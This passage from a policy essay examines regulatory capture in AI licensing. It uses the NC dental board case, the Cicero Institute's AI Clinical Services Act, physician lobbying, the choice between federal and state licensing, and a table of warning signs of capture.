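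The best-known example is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Dentists elected practicing dentists to six of the board's eight seats. When people without dental licenses began to offer cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to whitening kiosks. The kiosks closed, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry.

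This comes close to passing the strict test. The board's letters deprived customers of a cheaper service, and eight of the ten members who served in the period had earned substantial fees from whitening. The board could reply that whitening by untrained people might damage teeth, so whether this was capture depends partly on how large that risk was.

The Court ruled only that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates loses the immunity from federal antitrust law that state agencies normally have, unless the state actively supervises it. Justice Alito objected in dissent that an industry can capture an agency even if nobody from the industry sits on it. His point applies well to AI, where an AI company might influence an official who has never worked for one.

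### A bill to license AI as a health care provider

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). One of the most ambitious proposals is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute, according to Nonalgorithmic.

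The institute posted version 2.0 of the bill in August and version 2.1 on September 25. The details here come from version 2.0. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, version 2.1 keeps all five provisions that matter most for capture.

A company starts with a provisional license, normally for two years. It gets a full one if its AI performs at least as well as human clinicians. In the meantime, the head of the state's licensing division can limit how many patients the AI treats, where, and for which conditions, or require physicians to check its work.

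These limits have a large exception. The company may treat any consenting patient who has a physician's referral and meets one of six criteria, which include having several chronic conditions, living in an area short of clinicians, or being unable to see a clinician soon enough. A great many adults would qualify. The text doesn't prohibit the company's medical director, who is a physician, from signing the referrals. The exception would weaken the main benefit of a staged license, which is that a fault harms few people at first, and it could bring in some of the sickest patients early.

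The division has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the company's research plan needs a full ethics review. If it misses the deadline, the company can get an automatic provisional license for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. Software that handled 5,000 patients a day would handle 450,000 in that time, so it could do much more harm than a nurse could.

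Deadlines can affect safety even when officials meet them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. A drug stays off the market if the FDA is late, but under the Cicero bill a late decision lets the applicant in, so a legislature could loosen the rules by understaffing the division.

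An advisory board must approve, by a two-thirds vote, any new general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do or makes entry much harder. The rule also needs written findings that it addresses a real risk to patients in the least restrictive way.

During the provisional period, a company that substantially complies with the law would owe damages for pain and suffering only up to a cap, which each state would set. If the cap is $250,000 and a court finds that a patient lost $200,000 in income and is due another $1.5 million for pain and suffering, the patient would get $450,000 instead of $1.7 million. The cap would not apply to gross negligence or worse. It would cost retired people and children the most, because they have little income to lose.

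No other licensing board could restrict the lawful use of licensed AI services or clinicians' reliance on them. A medical board could still discipline a physician for independent misconduct, and presumably could still send a letter like the one Utah's board sent, but it could not require physicians to double-check the AI.

The bill also includes real protections for patients, so quoting only the provisions that help companies would overstate the case for capture. Companies would need malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. They could not show advertisements during treatment, and would have to keep a record of each version of their system for two years. The division could audit whether an AI steers patients toward affiliated pharmacies or specialists, and could suspend a company without a vote of the board.

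### Counting the votes

The August text gives the advisory board nine members: four licensed health care providers, one member of the public and four at-large members with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. A two-thirds majority is six votes, so the at-large members could block a restriction by voting together, even if the other five members wanted it. Nothing in the bill prevents at-large members from owning shares in AI companies, although a state's general ethics laws might.

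The Iowa Legislature considered an earlier version, *House Study Bill 766*, under which an eleven-member board would have issued licenses itself. A restriction would have needed a two-thirds vote, or eight members, so the board's four at-large members could again have blocked it by voting together.

Requiring a vote is a sensible way to stop a board full of clinicians from restricting AI as North Carolina's dentists restricted teeth-whitening kiosks. But the requirement applies only to new restrictions, and the head of the division could loosen a rule without it. If a new kind of error appeared across several companies, the state would need six votes and substantial evidence to tighten the rules for all of them. It would be fairer to require the same majority to tighten or loosen a rule, or to let a set number of serious errors trigger a temporary restriction without a vote.

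The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time without giving a reason. The bill limits them to two terms partly to avoid capture, but a term limit gives little protection if a company can persuade the governor to replace a member who votes against it.

### What the authors and their critics say

The Cicero Institute argues that patients already suffer from closed rural hospitals and long waits, and that people will use AI for medical advice whatever the law says. It argues that a license would bring this use under supervision. It also says the two-thirds vote would prevent capture, because decisions would rest on safety data rather than "professional turf wars".

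The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a January memo, openly promises legal certainty for investors and new markets for startups that would not have to wait years for federal clearance. An undated summary, also called *The AI Clinical Services Act*, recommends the bill to states as an "Anti-California" strategy that will attract companies. It says the "Medical Board" would verify safety data before a company got full access, but the August text gives this job to the head of the licensing division, not the medical board.

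Nurses and physicians have objected strongly to the bill. In *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents many nurses as well as teachers, the head of the Montana Nurses Association says the bill would give hospitals another reason to understaff, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, expects AI systems to bill for as much as possible and sees no accountability for their mistakes. He also thinks fewer doctors would choose primary care.

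The bill partly answers Massey. It makes the company liable to the patient, and state health programs would normally pay for results or per patient instead of per service. But a company can close, and no individual clinician would have made the decision. Massey's prediction about primary care is plausible, but nobody can test it until a state adopts such a license.

The lobbying has not yet succeeded. Versions of the bill failed in Iowa and Idaho this year, according to Nonalgorithmic. At a hearing in Iowa, only the Cicero Institute's lobbyist spoke for the bill, according to Iowa Public Radio (2026), while a lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained human to check the AI's work. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, marked the bill down for the opposite reason, that it would create a new licensing program with broad powers. The American Legislative Exchange Council,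 where state legislators vote on model bills, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The Cicero Institute could turn to Montana next, according to AFT.

This is not capture by the strict test, because no state has adopted the bill and so policy has not changed. The institute clearly wants to help AI companies, but it is a policy group, not a company, and its published reasons also include access for patients. If a state passed the bill, an investigator would want to know who funds the institute, which companies commented on the drafts and whether any of them then applied. Changes between drafts would also be useful evidence. Iowa's version required an AI that recommended an affiliated provider to show the patient at least two unaffiliated alternatives, where reasonably available, while the August text requires only that the company disclose the connection.

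### The same questions for physicians

Physicians have at least as clear an interest in the outcome, because some of them will earn less if AI can treat patients alone. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physicians (Fierce Healthcare, *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*). Its chief executive said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (quoted in Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

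*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution, proposed that the American Medical Association write model laws to prevent AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. It makes no exception for an AI that proves safer than physicians.

The resolution also reprints existing AMA policy. Under that policy, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be able to override AI in medical decisions, and that person is defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This would exclude nurse practitioners, even for tasks they already do alone in some states. The policy also says that specialty societies and other clinical experts should set the standards for AI in their own fields. They know the work well, but they would be setting standards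 for their members' competitors.

Each side would also like to limit its own liability. The Cicero bill caps AI companies' liability, and doctors want protection from liability for AI's mistakes, according to the headline of Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Iowa's version of the bill would have applied the same cap that already protects the state's doctors in malpractice suits, so it is less of a special favor to AI companies than it looks.

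Physicians have had more success with legislatures than the Cicero Institute has. Copic's *Legislative Landscape* (2026) credits the Iowa Medical Society with a new state law on AI in utilization review, in which insurers decide whether care is necessary. This law may well help patients, since it mainly affects insurers. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment to personally review everything it produces before making a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

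The Texas rule guarantees work for clinicians, but their review also catches errors, and a legislature could reasonably have adopted the rule without any pressure from physicians. To call it capture, someone would have to show that the review does patients little good and that physicians' groups lobbied for it to protect their incomes. The benefit to patients will become easier to check as trials compare AI alone with AI under review. If several good trials found no benefit and medical societies still fought to keep the review, the case for capture would be much stronger.

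The AMA's October framework counts in physicians' favor because it would let an AI agent take on clinical functions if evidence supports it. But the framework is hard to reconcile with the proposed resolution, and the association's response to the first favorable trials will show which of the two it takes more seriously.

### One agency or fifty

A developer license would probably put five to ten very large companies under one federal agency. Each would gain or lose a great deal from the agency's decisions, and they could coordinate easily. The agency would depend on them for information, because few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. The companies could also offer agency staff much higher salaries. Capture would affect every frontier model in the country.

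On the other hand, reporters and advocacy groups would be watching, and they can follow one agency closely. Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill within days of its leak. Large developers are also rivals, so one may expose a rule that favors another. A company does not capture anyone by writing a bill, since legislators can ignore it.

Deployment licenses would spread decisions among many authorities. Physicians would try to influence the license for medical agents, banks would try to influence the one for payment agents, and vendors would lobby for easier terms in both. Each lobbying victory would matter less, and opposing groups might check each other, as the medical board and the AI office have done in Utah. But most of these decisions would get little attention, because few reporters cover state board meetings on subjects like physical therapy software.

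A simple calculation shows how the risks differ. Suppose any authority has a 10% chance of capture. A single federal agency then has a 10% chance of being captured for the whole country. With 50 state authorities, and assuming for simplicity that the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is captured is

1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 99.5%,

although on average only five of the 50 would be. That might be the better outcome, because the other 45 would show what the captured ones were doing wrong.

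The advantage shrinks if states must accept each other's licenses. Under the Cicero bill, a company with an unrestricted license in one state could get one in another without repeating the provisional stage, unless the first state's rules were materially less protective or the company was in trouble there. Companies would then have a reason to start in the state with the most lenient authority, and a state that wanted to attract them would have a reason to be lenient. Mutual recognition saves good companies from applying 50 times, so a reasonable compromise would be for states to accept each other's test results but make their own licensing decisions.

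An outsider could also prove capture more easily under deployment licensing than under developer licensing. A developer license depends largely on judgments about rare disasters, so a regulator who approves a risky model can always say that the evidence was unclear. A deployment license can depend on a measured error rate. If the authority rejected a startup whose agent made one mistake in 5,000 bills but approved a large company's agent that made one in 1,000, anyone with the test results could see that something was wrong.

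### Signs to watch

Whoever chooses the test has a lot of power, because nobody has settled how good an AI must be. Tanner reports that the head of the Coalition for Health AI told a conference "we don't know" whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis. His coalition, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on medical AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. *AI Governance in Health Care*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, already calls the guidance a new standard of care. The Cicero bill would let a state accept such outside accreditation as proof of performance. This could save the state from writing a poor test, but the state should find out who paid for the outside test and who voted on the passing score.

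Fees can also make an authority reluctant to act against the companies that pay them. The Cicero bill would end any state funding for the board once fees covered its costs. If ten companies each paid $200,000 toward a $2 million budget, revoking one license would cost the authority a tenth of its income. Paying fees into the state's general fund and setting the authority's budget separately would mostly remove this problem.

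Job moves are harder to interpret, because an authority needs people who understand the industry. The best evidence comes from patents, where Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them. An AI authority could check its examiners the same way and ask a second examiner to repeat a sample of the tests.

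Industry pressure can also delay rules. Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) reports that Colorado lawmakers postponed a broad law on AI transparency after strong lobbying by technology companies and other concerns. A count of licenses would not show such delays, so the dates when rules were due are also worth tracking.

None of the signs in the table proves capture. A low refusal rate, for example, may only mean that weak applicants do not apply. The signs are most useful when several appear together and when the authority has published the figures since its first year, before anyone had an interest in hiding a change.

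| Sign | Human precedent | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | Members of the profession hold most of the seats on about 85% of state boards | Vendors or specialty societies choose the cases and the passing score |
| Exemptions for incumbents | Accountants who already had licenses did not need the extra year of college | Older products stay on the market without passing a new test that newcomers must pass |
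| Time and cost to a license | Electricians need several years of classes and apprenticeship | Startups wait longer than large companies whose agents have similar error rates |
| Refusals and revocations | Tennessee boards pursued unlicensed workers but were often lenient with license holders | The authority turns away many newcomers but never suspends a large company after serious errors |
| Fee dependence | Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review | One or two companies supply most of the authority's budget |
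| Job moves | Patent examiners approved more applications from their future employers | Examiners pass more agents from companies that later hire them |
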